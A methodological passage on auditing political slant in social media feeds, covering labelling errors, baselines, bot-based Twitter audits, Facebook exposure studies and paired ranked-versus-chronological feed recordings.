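Some models also label opinionated posts as neutral. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), three small open models labeled 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it. One model labeled 27.9% as opposed and the other two 43.9%, mostly because they labeled firm opponents as neutral. Rewording the prompt helped only in some cases, and the best combination of model and prompt labeled 53.9% as opposed. In a feed audit, labels like these would miss a good deal of right-leaning content.

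Frontier models in late 2026 are far more capable than the ones in these tests, so the sizes of the errors probably do not carry over, but the errors could still be one-sided. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found left-leaning or centrist tendencies in state-of-the-art models, along with a negative bias towards right-conservative parties. That test had models predict parliamentary votes rather than label posts, so it is a reason to check a labeller but does not prove that its labels are wrong.

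### How much politics, which way and how extreme

Many audits give non-political posts a leaning score of zero and average the scores over the whole feed. This average equals the political share of the feed multiplied by the average leaning of its political posts, so quite different changes can move it by the same amount. In a hypothetical feed of 50 posts, 10 of them political, the average would double if the feed had 20 political posts with the same average leaning, or if the 10 posts leaned twice as far on average.

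| Feed | Political posts | Political share | Average leaning of political posts | Average distance from zero | Average over all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 20 at −0.5 | 40% | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Ranked, less politics | 10 at −0.5 | 20% | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Ranked, milder politics | 20 at −0.25 | 40% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Ranked, more mixed politics | 15 at −0.5, 5 at +0.5 | 40% | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

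All three ranked feeds show a slant of +0.10 against the chronological one. In the first, the only change is that other content has replaced some of the political posts. Duskin and colleagues suspect that this explains part of their result for accounts with left-leaning networks, whose share of election posts fell from 30.5% to 24.9% under ranking. Extremity can also change independently. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* reports that in the Twitter experiment where ranking cut the share of news, the remaining news came from less extreme sources, contrary to what the researchers had expected. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* likewise treats political, polarising, toxic and right-leaning content as separate categories. An audit should report at least the political share, the average leaning of the political posts and their average distance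 from zero.

Deciding which posts are political also introduces errors. Duskin and colleagues selected election posts by keyword, and their labels agreed with two human readers 90% and 84% of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each other (89%). One post labelled election-related said that Jesus would never be removed from office. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, the best existing detector of political text did well on every dataset except a collection of news articles, on which it scored 33%. The researchers had marked every article in that collection as political because the articles carried leaning labels, so some of the detector's apparent errors may have been correct classifications.

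### Setting zero, and errors that do not cancel

Auditors choose where to put the zero on a political scale. Chen and colleagues used USA Today, which they treated as centrist. Its 200 latest tweets averaged +0.058 on the raw link scale and −0.246 on the raw hashtag scale, and the researchers subtracted those values from every score. A feed with a raw hashtag average of −0.10 therefore moved to +0.146, on the other side of zero. The slant between two fully scored feeds stays the same, because the same value is subtracted from both. But the choice of zero affects any statement that a feed "leans right", any sorting into left and right, and any measure of extremity. It also affects the slant between feeds if the auditor assigns zero to posts without a score.

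Labelling errors may also cancel, depending on which posts they affect. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, such as inconsistent judgements of ambiguous posts, from systematic error, which pushes labels in a predictable direction. Random error in numerical scores averages out over many posts, but with yes-or-no labels it shrinks the measured slant. In the earlier example, right-leaning posts made up 56% of the ranked feed and 34% of the chronological feed. If a labeller misses 20% of right-leaning posts and wrongly marks 10% of the others as right-leaning in both feeds, the measured shares are 49.2% and 33.8%. The measured slant falls from 22 points to about 15 but keeps its direction.

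If a labeller's errors differ between the feeds, an audit can measure a slant that doesn't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the algebra for two groups of equal size. If a labeller scores one group δ/2 too high and the other δ/2 too low, the average error is zero, but the difference between the groups is wrong by δ. So if a model scores ranked posts 0.03 too far right and chronological posts 0.03 too far left, the measured slant is 0.06 too far right. This could easily happen if ranking favours angry posts and the model scores angry posts as more conservative than they are. If the true slant is small, the measured slant can have the opposite sign. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes this among the errors that a choice of model or prompt can cause. In such cases, the human labels and the model's labels both show a significant difference, but in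 opposite directions.

Checking totals will not catch such errors. One of Kotte's models estimated that 43.0% of 500 tweets were hate speech, which was correct, but Kotte's error rates imply that it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 others. An auditor should draw the validation sample from both feeds, hide from the human labellers which feed each post came from, and report the errors separately by feed and by political side.

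### Beyond the American scale

Most of these methods assume two parties. #voteblue and #votered mean little outside the United States, and the website scores of Yang and colleagues rest on US voter records and a data company's estimate of how likely each voter is to vote Democrat. Auditors elsewhere can count how often each party appears. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) counted how often 436 politicians from eight parties appeared in the "For You" feed. The far-right AfD appeared most, and both ends of the spectrum were over-represented. On a single left–right scale, extra posts from the far left and the far right would partly cancel out, so the average could look unremarkable. This method leaves out most of the feed, because most posts came from people who were not politicians.

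A second axis helps in scoring parties that do not fit on a single left-right scale. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties, has one scale for economic questions and another for social and cultural questions. Germany's BSW, which the election audit puts on the far left, combines left-wing economics with a restrictive position on immigration. A feed that showed more BSW posts could move left on the economic scale and right on the social and cultural one.

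## Comparing the timeline with what friends posted

Once posts have leaning scores, an auditor can compare the home timeline with friends' posts by subtraction:

slant = s_h − s_f,

where s_h is the average score of the posts in an account's home timeline and s_f is the average score of posts by its friends.

The difference measures the effect of ranking only if s_h comes from the feed people actually see and s_f describes the posts that could have appeared in it. Both conditions are hard to meet from outside a platform.

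### Fifteen bots that acted at random

People differ in age, income and politics, all of which affect who they follow and what they like. An auditor who compares a conservative's feed with a liberal's therefore can't easily tell which differences come from the platform. Chen and colleagues instead ran 15 bots, which they called drifters, on Twitter from 10 July to 1 December 2019.

Each bot started by following one news source: *The Nation* (left), *The Washington Post* (centre-left), *USA Today* (centre), *The Wall Street Journal* (centre-right) or *Breitbart News* (right). Three bots started from each source. Each bot then followed five random friends and five random followers of its source, which gave it 11 friends. After that, a program ran the bot without human help.

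The program acted 20 to 30 times a day, never between midnight and 7 a.m. It drew each action at random, with probabilities of 35% for liking a post, 25% for following an account, 15% for posting, 10% each for reposting and unfollowing, and 5% for replying, and then drew a target. For half of its follows, it looked at the accounts that three of the bot's friends followed, and favoured those that more than one of the three followed. The program could not understand what it read, so it treated political and non-political posts alike. Any political differences between the groups of bots therefore had to start with the first account each bot followed and grow through what Twitter and its users sent them.

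The researchers used only 15 bots because bots that share posts at random can spread misinformation to real people. Every day, they collected the 50 latest posts from each bot's home timeline and 500 posts by its friends. They scored both sets by hashtags and, separately, by links. For each method, they subtracted the friends' score (s_f) from the home timeline's score (s_h).

### Mostly small differences

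The paper's supplement gives the result for each group. The table shows which way the timeline leaned relative to friends' posts, followed by Cohen's d. This is the average daily difference divided by the standard deviation of the daily differences. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| First account followed | By hashtags | By links |
|---|---|---|
| The Nation | left, 0.30 | right, 0.21 |
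| The Washington Post | right, 0.13 | left, 0.12 |
| USA Today | right, 0.09 | left, 0.76 |
| The Wall Street Journal | right, 0.24 | left, 0.21 |
| Breitbart News | left, 0.56 | left, 0.26 |

Chen and colleagues treat all but two of these results as small. Measured by hashtags, the Breitbart bots' timelines leaned less far to the right than their friends' posts did. Measured by links, the USA Today bots' timelines were to the left of their friends' posts.

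Neither exception is good evidence that Twitter preferred one side. The two scoring methods disagree about the direction in four of the five groups, including the USA Today bots, and agree only for the Breitbart bots. The researchers suggest that Twitter may have removed or demoted posts from unreliable sites and fake accounts, which could explain the Breitbart result. If such posts are mostly partisan, filtering them out would move the feed closer to the centre.

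This version of Cohen's d depends on both how large a difference is and how steady it is. If the daily differences had a standard deviation of 0.05, a d of 0.76 would mean an average slant of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would mean 0.15. Auditors should therefore also report the difference in points on the leaning scale.

The results depended heavily on the link scores. In an earlier version of the paper, *Neutral Bots Reveal Political Bias on Social Media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2020) scored links with a list of 500 news sites. By that list, the Nation bots' timelines leaned to the right of their friends' posts (d = 0.99) and the Breitbart bots' timelines leaned to the left (d = 0.94), and the researchers reported some evidence of "central bias in the news feed ranking algorithm". For the published version, they used scores for 19,000 sites,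 with the same bots and the same five months. The two large effects fell to 0.21 and 0.26, and the effect for the USA Today bots, which had been small or insignificant, became the largest in the table.

### How early follows shaped the feeds

The bots' surroundings changed considerably, even though s_h − s_f was mostly small. Bots that started from Breitbart or The Wall Street Journal generally stayed on the right in what they saw and shared. Those that started on the left drifted towards the centre and began to share more conservative posts. Exceptions included one Washington Post bot that ended up among conservative accounts and one Wall Street Journal bot that moved left after it happened to follow CNN.

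The Breitbart bots also attracted more followers, averaging 194 by mid-November, compared with 98 for the Nation bots and 37 for the USA Today bots. Almost 15% of the links in the Breitbart bots' timelines led to low-credibility sites, a higher share than in any other group, and that figure does not include links to Breitbart itself.

The difference s_h − s_f cannot capture any of this, because s_h and s_f both move to the right when a bot follows more conservatives.

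The evidence that a bot's first follow matters has weaknesses. A single news source represented each political position, so a contrast between the Breitbart and Nation bots may reflect something other than politics, such as how popular each outlet is among its own side. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that a source's popularity among like-minded users correlated with how many followers the bots gained. The bots could never unfollow their first account, which probably made the first choice more lasting than it would be for a person. Twitter suspended two of the three Breitbart bots in mid-November, and the researchers neglected to reactivate them until the end of the experiment.

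### The bots never saw the ranked feed

Chen's team collected the timelines through Twitter's API, which lets programs exchange data with the platform. Duskin and colleagues point out that the API never supplied the ranked timeline. The bots received recent posts from their friends, while a person who opened the app in 2019 normally saw a feed that Twitter had ranked.

Because of this limit, the comparison could not directly test the effect of Twitter's ranking. The 50 posts used to calculate s_h were the most recent ones in the timeline, so s_h − s_f compared some of the friends' posts with other posts by the same friends. If Twitter's ranking had filled every user's screen with Republican politicians that autumn, or hidden all of them, the bots' timelines would have reflected it only indirectly, through changes in what other people posted and whom they followed.

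The researchers write that the posts people see might differ from the ones they analysed because the interface does not provide the recommendation algorithm's output. They also list as a limitation that the study was "unable to evaluate" the effects of personalised ranking, friend suggestions, account suspensions and advertisements. But in the abstract they report no strong or consistent evidence of "political bias in the news feed", and in the discussion they treat "the political neutrality of the news feed curation" as established. Most readers would take these phrases to refer to the ranked feed. The wording seems to be left over from the 2020 version, which described s_h − s_f as a measure of bias in the ranking algorithm and did not mention that the interface left ranking out.

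The publicity made stronger claims. Indiana University opened its press release by citing the accusation that platforms intentionally amplify liberal content, then said the study "finds this is not the case". The university's research group announced that bias on Twitter came from user interactions and abuse "rather than platform algorithms". Neither text mentions that the bots received an unranked timeline.

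The experiment could not support that contrast, because the bots had little exposure to the platform's algorithms. They did not use Twitter's own suggestions of whom to follow, since the program imitated those suggestions by looking at friends of friends. The bots encountered ranking directly only through trending topics, from which they took the top posts for about 9% of their actions. The people around them had been using ranked feeds since 2016, so ranking may have partly shaped the networks that the bots ended up in.

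The null result does provide weak evidence against heavy, one-sided suppression before ranking, for 15 accounts in the second half of 2019. If Twitter had secretly withheld posts by right-wing accounts from their followers at that stage, and had also withheld them from timelines delivered through the interface, those posts would have counted towards s_f but not s_h. The bots with right-wing friends would then have shown a large leftward slant. The Breitbart bots did show a leftward difference, but it was small by links and medium by hashtags. The audit does not cover posts that Twitter removed altogether.

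In an author's version of the paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that their findings did not support claims that platforms censor political speech. In the journal version, they wrote only that the results could help inform the debate about such claims, which is closer to what they measured.

### Counting friends or counting posts

Even with the right feed, the subtraction can produce a slant that does not exist. Suppose an account has ten friends. Nine of them post once in a day, and each of those posts scores −0.2. The tenth posts 41 times, always at +0.8. The average friend scores

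(9 × −0.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = −0.10,

while the average post scores

(9 × −0.2 + 41 × 0.8) / 50 = +0.62.

A chronological feed that shows all 50 posts averages +0.62. An auditor who weights the friends equally will compare that with a baseline of −0.10 and report a slant of 0.72 to the right, on a scale only two points long, even though the feed is unranked.

It is a mistake to count posts in the feed but people in the baseline. If the auditor counts posts in both, the slant is zero. It is also zero if the auditor counts each author once in both, but only because this feed shows every post. Suppose the feed instead shows only 20 posts, 16 from the busy friend and one each from four quiet friends, which is close to the proportions in the full set. By posts, the feed averages +0.60, almost the same as the baseline. By authors, it averages 0.00, and the slant is +0.10, because five of the nine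 quiet friends have dropped out of the feed, while the busy friend is almost certain to appear in it.

Counting posts is therefore the safer default. Counting authors is better for checking whether ranking gives each friend equal exposure. For that, an auditor can draw random sets of posts from the pool, each with as many posts as the feed, and see which authors appear by chance.

It is unclear how Chen's team weighted friends. The paper says that s_f comes from the friends' "500 collective tweets", and neither the paper nor its supplement explains how the researchers drew the 500. The guide to their published code, OSoMe's *DrifterBot*, lists the scripts that calculate the scores but does not describe the sampling either. (OSoMe is the university's Observatory on Social Media.)

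If the researchers pooled all friends' posts and took the newest 500, s_f was in effect the score of a longer chronological feed, and busy friends had the same influence on both averages. If they took an equal number from each friend, each of a Breitbart bot's roughly 300 friends contributed one or two posts, and s_f was close to the average friend's score. A few busy accounts could then explain both exceptions. For example, news outlets post links all day, so a handful of left-leaning outlets among the USA Today bots' friends would move the timelines' link scores to the left but barely change their hashtag scores. This explanation is a guess, but someone could check it using the public code.

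### Posts that are in only one of the two sets

The two sets of posts can also cover different periods. If an account has 200 friends who each post five times a day, it receives 1,000 posts a day. If those posts are evenly spaced, the latest 50 go back 72 minutes and the latest 500 go back 12 hours. An hour after a televised debate, s_h would consist mostly of reactions to the debate and s_f mostly of an ordinary day's posts. If conservatives reacted more, the auditor would measure a rightward slant. Taking an equal number of posts from each friend makes the mismatch worse, since the last two posts of someone who posts once a month can go back more than a month.

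Reposts belong in the baseline because they take up space in the feed. Many people write about their own lives but repost political posts by others, so an auditor who collects only what friends wrote themselves will find a nearly apolitical baseline, and the feed will look partisan by comparison. Counting every repost separately creates the opposite error. If ten friends repost the same article and the platform shows it once, the baseline contains ten copies and the feed contains one, so the baseline gives extra weight to whatever is popular among the friends.

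Many replies could never have appeared in the home timeline, and the auditor needs to leave those out of the baseline. On Twitter at the time, a friend's reply normally reached the home timeline only of people who also followed the person being replied to, but the friend's user timeline listed every reply. Someone who posted three holiday photographs and 40 replies arguing with politicians would therefore have a very political user timeline, though their followers would mostly not have seen the replies.

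Deleted posts can even reverse the direction of the result. Suppose an auditor records the timeline at noon and collects the friends' posts at midnight, and moderators remove a batch of right-wing spam in between. The spam is in the recorded timeline but not in the collected posts, so s_h is to the right of s_f, and the platform appears to favour accounts it has just acted against. Recording both sets at the same time prevents this.

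Auditors can check how much these problems matter by applying the measure to a chronological feed before a ranked one. Without ranking, s_h − s_f should be close to zero, and any remaining difference comes from the method or the platform's filters. Chen's team ran this check unintentionally. Their two exceptions are medium-sized differences in a feed without personalised ranking, so an auditor who found differences of that size in a ranked feed could not safely attribute them to the ranking.

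### Chronological feeds that differ from the friend list

The audit of the 2022 US midterm elections shows the same problem with real accounts. Duskin and colleagues grew the friend lists of 20 automated accounts, each starting from one Senate candidate, and analysed the 18 with complete data. From 2 to 25 November 2022, they recorded both the ranked and the chronological feed, which they could do because, unlike Chen's team, they logged in through the website. They also averaged the leaning of each account's friends, counting every friend once. These averages were −0.65 for the left-leaning group, −0.04 for the neutral group and +0.72 for the right-leaning group.

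For the left-leaning and neutral accounts, the authors in the chronological feed leaned significantly further left than the friends did on average, and for the right-leaning accounts they leaned further right. Ranking cannot have caused these differences. A likely reason is that committed partisans post and repost more than other people. Accounts that took no part in election talk scored zero in this audit, so a friend list with many quiet, apolitical members has an average near the middle, while the feed mostly contains posts from people who talk about politics.

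The choice between the two baselines changes the conclusion about ranking for one group, the left-leaning accounts. Their ranked feeds leaned to the right of their chronological feeds but did not differ significantly from the average of their friends. One auditor could report that Twitter pushed these users to the right, and another that it gave them a fair picture of the people they followed. Duskin's team describes the shift as a correction towards the partisanship of the network. For neutral accounts, the ranked feed leaned to the right of both baselines.

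### What Facebook's friends shared, saw and clicked

Outsiders have to reconstruct what an account's friends posted, but a platform has records of it, along with what it displayed and what people clicked. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, used such records from July 2014 to January 2015 for 10.1 million US users who had stated their politics on their profiles. The researchers selected links to hard news, such as politics and world affairs, and scored each article by the politics of the people who shared it. They called an article cross-cutting for a user if its score put it on the opposite political side from that user.

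Users' friendships were the first filter on the news they saw. If users had received news from random people on Facebook, about 45% of it would have been cross-cutting for liberals and 40% for conservatives. Of the news their friends shared, 24% was cross-cutting for liberals and 35% for conservatives.

Averaged over liberals and conservatives, cross-cutting articles made up 29.5% of the news that friends shared, 28.5% of the news that appeared in the feed and 24.9% of the news that people clicked. Ranking made cross-cutting articles 8% less likely to appear than same-side articles for liberals and 5% less likely for conservatives. After adjustment for position in the feed, liberals were 6% less likely to click on cross-cutting articles than on same-side ones, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

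A summary that accompanies the abstract of Bakshy and colleagues' paper gives reductions of roughly 15% from ranking and 70% from clicking, which are much larger than the averages imply. A fall from 29.5% to 28.5% is a relative reduction of about 3%, and a fall from 28.5% to 24.9% is a relative reduction of about 13%.

The researchers concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to the other side more than ranking did. Their figures also give an estimate of how ranking affected political slant. If every article that is not cross-cutting counts as coming from the user's own side, ranking moved liberals' feeds about one and a half percentage points to the left and conservatives' feeds a little over one point to the right. These shifts nearly cancel when averaged over the two groups, so ranking did little to favor either party overall.

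Critics pointed out that most Facebook users do not state their politics on their profiles, and those who do may be more partisan than the rest, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary users. They also noted that the headline comparison between ranking and choice does not hold for liberals, for whom ranking had the larger effect (8% against 6%). Their final objection was that the two effects are hard to separate, because the system ranks posts partly by what people clicked before, and people click more on posts near the top. The adjustment for position accounts for the effect of position on clicks, but not for the effect of past clicks on ranking.

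The researchers' employer was another concern. The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, noted at the time that they were data scientists at Facebook and that outsiders could not repeat the analysis on the company's records. In a company blog post, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Adamic and Messing presented their research as running counter to fears of echo chambers and filter bubbles. Their follow-up essay, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), more modestly described the paper as a first attempt to measure all three stages. They also released replication data, including political leaning scores for 500 news sites. Chen's team took the link scores for the 2020 version of the bot audit from that data.

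### Facebook during the 2020 election

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on a far larger scale. Academic researchers worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, and used aggregated data for 208 million US users from September 2020 to the beginning of February 2021. They compared the political news that could have appeared in users' feeds (potential exposure), the news that did appear (actual exposure), and the news that users clicked, liked, shared or commented on (engagement). Potential exposure included posts from Pages and groups as well as friends, and Pages and groups divided audiences by politics more than friends did.

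Segregation between conservative and liberal audiences was high at the first stage and rose at each of the next two. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. That part contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false.

The amount of segregation depends on whether the researcher looks at websites or at articles. One common index takes the conservative share of the audience for the average item that conservatives see, and subtracts the same figure for liberals. Suppose a newspaper publishes two articles. The first reaches 80 conservatives and 20 liberals, and the second 20 conservatives and 80 liberals. For the website as a whole, the audience is half conservative, so the index is zero. For articles, it is

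(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

*Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on the website of Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 study, argues that much research understates how polarised news audiences are because it analyses them by website. It credits the 2023 study with publishing both kinds of estimate and discussing the problem. It also disputes that Facebook's ranking drove the segregation. In an experiment during the same election, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed. According to the commentary, the ranked feed contained less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological one. Duskin and colleagues, however, summarise the experiment as showing that ranking increased the proportion of content from like-minded sources. Both descriptions may be correct, because the commentary refers only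 to political content, while Duskin and colleagues refer to all content.

The experiment and the 2023 study may not contradict each other either, because they use different baselines. González-Bailón's team compared the feed with everything that could have appeared in it, while the experiment compared it with the newest posts. Ranking could easily make a feed more one-sided than the full pool but less one-sided than a chronological feed, where the busiest partisan Pages take up much of the space. Duskin's team also notes that Facebook's temporary measures around the election may have affected the experiment's results on untrustworthy sources. These measures may also have affected the 2023 study, which covers the same months.

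The difference between potential and actual exposure depends on how often people open the app and how far they scroll, as well as on ranking. Suppose the platform picks posts entirely at random. A strong partisan has 100 political posts available, 90 of them from their own side, and a moderate has 100, with 50 from their own side. The partisan scrolls through 30 and the moderate through 10. Own-side posts make up 70% of everything available to the two of them but 80% of everything they see (27 + 5 out of 40), because the partisan scrolls further. Totals across many users can rise in the same way. To rule this out, an auditor with access to the records can calculate the change for each user and then average the changes, which in this example are both zero.

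González-Bailón and colleagues also point out that Facebook's suggestions of friends, Pages and groups may have polarised the networks that supply the potential feed. Neither Facebook study can measure this influence.

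## Collecting ranked and chronological feeds from the same account

X users can switch between a ranked and a chronological feed, so an auditor can record both from one account within minutes. The follow list, the account's history and the day's news are then the same for both feeds, and none of them can explain a difference. For account i on visit t, the slant is

d(i, t) = s_r(i, t) − s_c(i, t),

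where s_r and s_c are the average leaning scores of the posts in the ranked and the chronological feed. The auditor averages d over each account's visits and then over accounts. In that order, an account that missed a week because the platform locked it counts as much as one that never missed a visit.

Auditors can use test accounts, whose friends and behaviour they control, or the accounts of volunteers, who have real friends and years of real behaviour. The method should also work on Threads and Bluesky, which offer both ranked and chronological feeds, but the paired recordings described below all come from Twitter and X.

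### Setting up test accounts

The early audits were small. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe two from spring 2020, each with eight test accounts. Bartley and colleagues (2021) paired their accounts, using one to read the ranked feed and the other to read the chronological feed. These test accounts followed 55 to 59 popular accounts from the argument over Covid-19 science. Ranking favoured popular posts, older posts and a minority of the accounts they followed. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) modelled their test accounts on typical users in the communities that follow members of the US Congress, and recorded 50 posts every morning and evening for a month. The ranked feeds showed fewer links to outside websites, a wider range of accounts and more partisan material than the chronological feeds.

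Later audits have been larger but involve the same decisions, starting with whom the accounts follow. Auditors can write the follow lists by hand. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) had each left-leaning account follow ten news outlets, seven rated centre-left and three rated left, plus Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and the Democrats' House and Senate accounts. Right-leaning accounts followed the right-leaning equivalents. Another team can easily reuse such a list, but few people follow 14 political accounts and nothing else.

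Auditors can also let the lists grow at random. For the 2022 midterm audit, Duskin and colleagues chose five close Senate races and started two accounts from each of the ten candidates. From September on, every account followed six more accounts twice a day. One account in each pair drew them from the people its friends had retweeted, and the other from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. At that rate, each would have had between about 400 and 750 friends when recording began in November. This method produces more realistic lists, but the auditor gives up control over their political leaning. All the accounts started from a partisan politician, yet eight of the 18 in the final analysis had friends whose average leaning was near the middle.

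The platform may also use the account's profile to personalise its feed. Ye's team randomised birth dates and the three interests that X makes new users choose, and used a VPN to reduce the influence of location. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* tested whether such details matter, using accounts that had the same political persona but differed in age, location or the gender suggested by their names. These differences had little effect on the feeds when averaged over all personas, but for individual personas, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, and in different directions. An auditor who gives every left-leaning account one profile and every right-leaning account another could therefore mistake an effect of age or location for an effect of politics.

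On each visit, a script opens one feed, scrolls to a fixed depth, saves the posts and then does the same with the other feed. Duskin's accounts logged in at random times between 6 and 9 in the morning and between 6 and 9 in the evening, Pacific time, and saved the first 50 posts of each feed, excluding advertisements. The script should immediately save each post's text, author, time and position, and the name of any friend who reposted it, because some posts will be gone by the evening. It should also alternate which feed it opens first, because X's ranking system filters out posts the user has already seen. A script that always reads the chronological feed first may therefore remove friends' newest posts from the ranked one.

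The AI-run accounts in the profile experiment made eight ten-minute visits a day at random times, four to each feed, so the researchers paired the feeds by day rather than by minute. Over 24 days, the differences in timing should average out, but on any one day the ranked visits could fall after a big news story and the chronological visits before it.

Platforms lock or suspend accounts that behave like bots. Duskin's audit lost two of its 20 accounts to Twitter's restrictions. The team that used AI-run accounts created them gradually, added human-like pauses between actions, matched each account's internet address to its supposed city and automated the email checks that unlock an account. Losses matter most when they fall on one political side, as they did when Twitter suspended two of the three *Breitbart* bots in the 2019 audit. An auditor should prepare spare accounts from the start,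 since one created halfway through has a shorter history than the account it replaces. The auditor should also report the number of missed visits for each political group.

Automated accounts may also break a platform's terms of service. The researchers who used the AI-run accounts consulted a law clinic and relied on a 2018 US court decision, which they read as allowing researchers to do this. Auditors in other countries would need their own legal advice.

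### The 2022 midterm audit

Duskin's 18 accounts made 48 visits each from 2 to 25 November 2022, beginning days after Musk bought Twitter. The visits yielded 1,728 feeds and 90,544 posts. That is about 5% more than 50 posts per feed, and the paper's main text does not explain the surplus.

The researchers modeled each feed's average author score statistically, using the type of feed, the leaning of the account's network (left, neutral or right) and an interaction between the two, which lets the effect of ranking differ between groups. The model also gave each account its own baseline, so each account served as its own control.

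Authors in the ranked feed leaned 0.12 further right than authors in the chronological feed, on the scale from −1 to +1. The difference between accounts with right-leaning and left-leaning networks was 1.54, about 13 times as large. Whom an account followed therefore affected its feed's slant far more than Twitter's ranking did.

In a 50-post feed, a shift of 0.12 could come from replacing three posts by left-leaning authors with three by right-leaning authors, or from replacing six posts by left-leaning authors with six by apolitical authors. The second change would not add any posts from the right. For accounts with left-leaning networks, election posts fell by nearly 6 percentage points, which may have been a change of this second kind. If all the lost posts came from left-leaning authors and were replaced by posts from apolitical authors, the average would move by a little under 0.06,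 about half of the measured shift.

The figure of 0.12 may describe only these left-leaning accounts. The researchers used the left-leaning network as the reference group, and in a model with an interaction, the coefficient for the feed usually gives the effect in that group. They report a small rightward shift in all three groups, but its size may differ in the neutral and right-leaning groups.

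The audit found other significant differences between the feeds:

| Measure | Accounts | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about the election | Left-leaning | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| Posts by politicians | All | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Average score of linked sites, from −10 (left) to +10 (right) | Neutral | −0.44 | +2.16 |
| Average score of linked sites, from −10 (left) to +10 (right) | Right-leaning | +4.63 | +5.49 |
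| Visits with at least one post about an election rumour | Right-leaning | 14.2% | 28.3% |

Ranking had no detectable effect on the amount of election content shown to neutral and right-leaning accounts. It increased exposure to posts by politicians in every group, most of all for right-leaning accounts. Auditors would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether Twitter was promoting politics, depending on whether they tracked only politicians or only election keywords.

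The neutral accounts' links moved 2.6 points to the right on a 20-point scale, or 0.26 on the scale used for authors. But ranking had removed most links, so this shift applies to a small part of the feed. The rumour figures come from a collection of posts about 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories, such as the claim that a ballot filled in with a Sharpie pen would not count. The researchers did not check whether each post endorsed its rumour, so some may have been corrections.

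The results for each partisan group come from only five accounts. Forty-eight visits give a precise picture of one account's feeds, but they provide little evidence of how much the feeds of another account with similar politics would differ.

### Strangers' posts in the 2024 election

A chronological feed contains no posts that the platform picks from accounts the user does not follow, so it cannot serve as a like-for-like baseline for those posts. By late 2024, such posts already made up most of the ranked feed. The abstract of Ye's paper gives their share of X's feed as about 50%, but the paper's data show 56% to 62% for accounts that followed at least one other account.

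Ye and colleagues solved the baseline problem by comparing accounts with one another. They ran four groups of 30 accounts: left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral. The balanced accounts followed centre-left and centre-right outlets and both presidential candidates, and the neutral accounts followed nobody. From 2 October to 19 November 2024, a script recorded 500 to 700 posts from each account's ranked feed four times a day, for a total of 9.79 million.

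The researchers counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts and gave less weight to appearances further down the feed. They then compared an author's weighted count in, say, the left-leaning accounts' feeds (E_left) with the count in the balanced accounts' feeds (E_balanced):

amplification = (E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1.

Adding 1 to both counts keeps rare authors from producing enormous percentages, but it also shrinks the results. An author whose weighted appearances triple from 1 to 3 gets an amplification of only 100%, and one whose appearances triple from 0.1 to 0.3 gets only 18%. These percentages are therefore not comparable with amplification figures from other audits.

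Left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning commentators than balanced accounts did, and less of Elon Musk and the conservative activists Charlie Kirk and Jack Posobiec. Right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. Authors who gained exposure gained an average of 37% in left-leaning accounts' feeds and 30% in right-leaning accounts' feeds. X had adapted its choice of unfollowed authors to the roughly 14 authors each account followed, though the accounts had not liked or clicked on anything.

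The neutral accounts showed what X served to a newcomer. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones had 30% of the weighted exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. This comparison implies an even split as the baseline, so it does not show whether X favoured the right or whether right-leaning authors were simply the most popular political voices on X that autumn. The lean did not carry over to balanced accounts, which followed a few sources from each side and saw a roughly even mix of the two.

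The weights are questionable. Ye's team assumed that the top fifth of a feed receives 70% of the attention, but that figure comes from research on how views divide among an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, not on how far people scroll. For a 500-post feed, the formula gives about 30% of the weight to the first 30 posts and about the same to all posts below the hundredth. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's French data, the median session was 30 posts, and fewer than 3% of sessions went past 100. The exposure figures therefore depend heavily on posts that most people would never have reached.

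### What passive accounts measure

Neither Duskin's nor Ye's accounts liked, clicked or replied to anything, so their feeds show how Twitter ranked posts when it had a user's follow list but no behaviour to learn from. Duskin and colleagues call this the recommender's "priors". They left engagement out because likes would have mixed the effect of the follow list with a feedback loop between ranking and behaviour and made the accounts harder to compare, and could have helped to spread false claims during an election.

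A slant in a passive account's ranked feed cannot come from the account's own likes, but it can come from other people's, because the ranking model learns from everyone. As Efstratiou and colleagues note, critics of automated audits argue that ranking systems largely reflect preferences learned from users. On that view, an audit must account for user behaviour to show that the system itself favours some kind of content.

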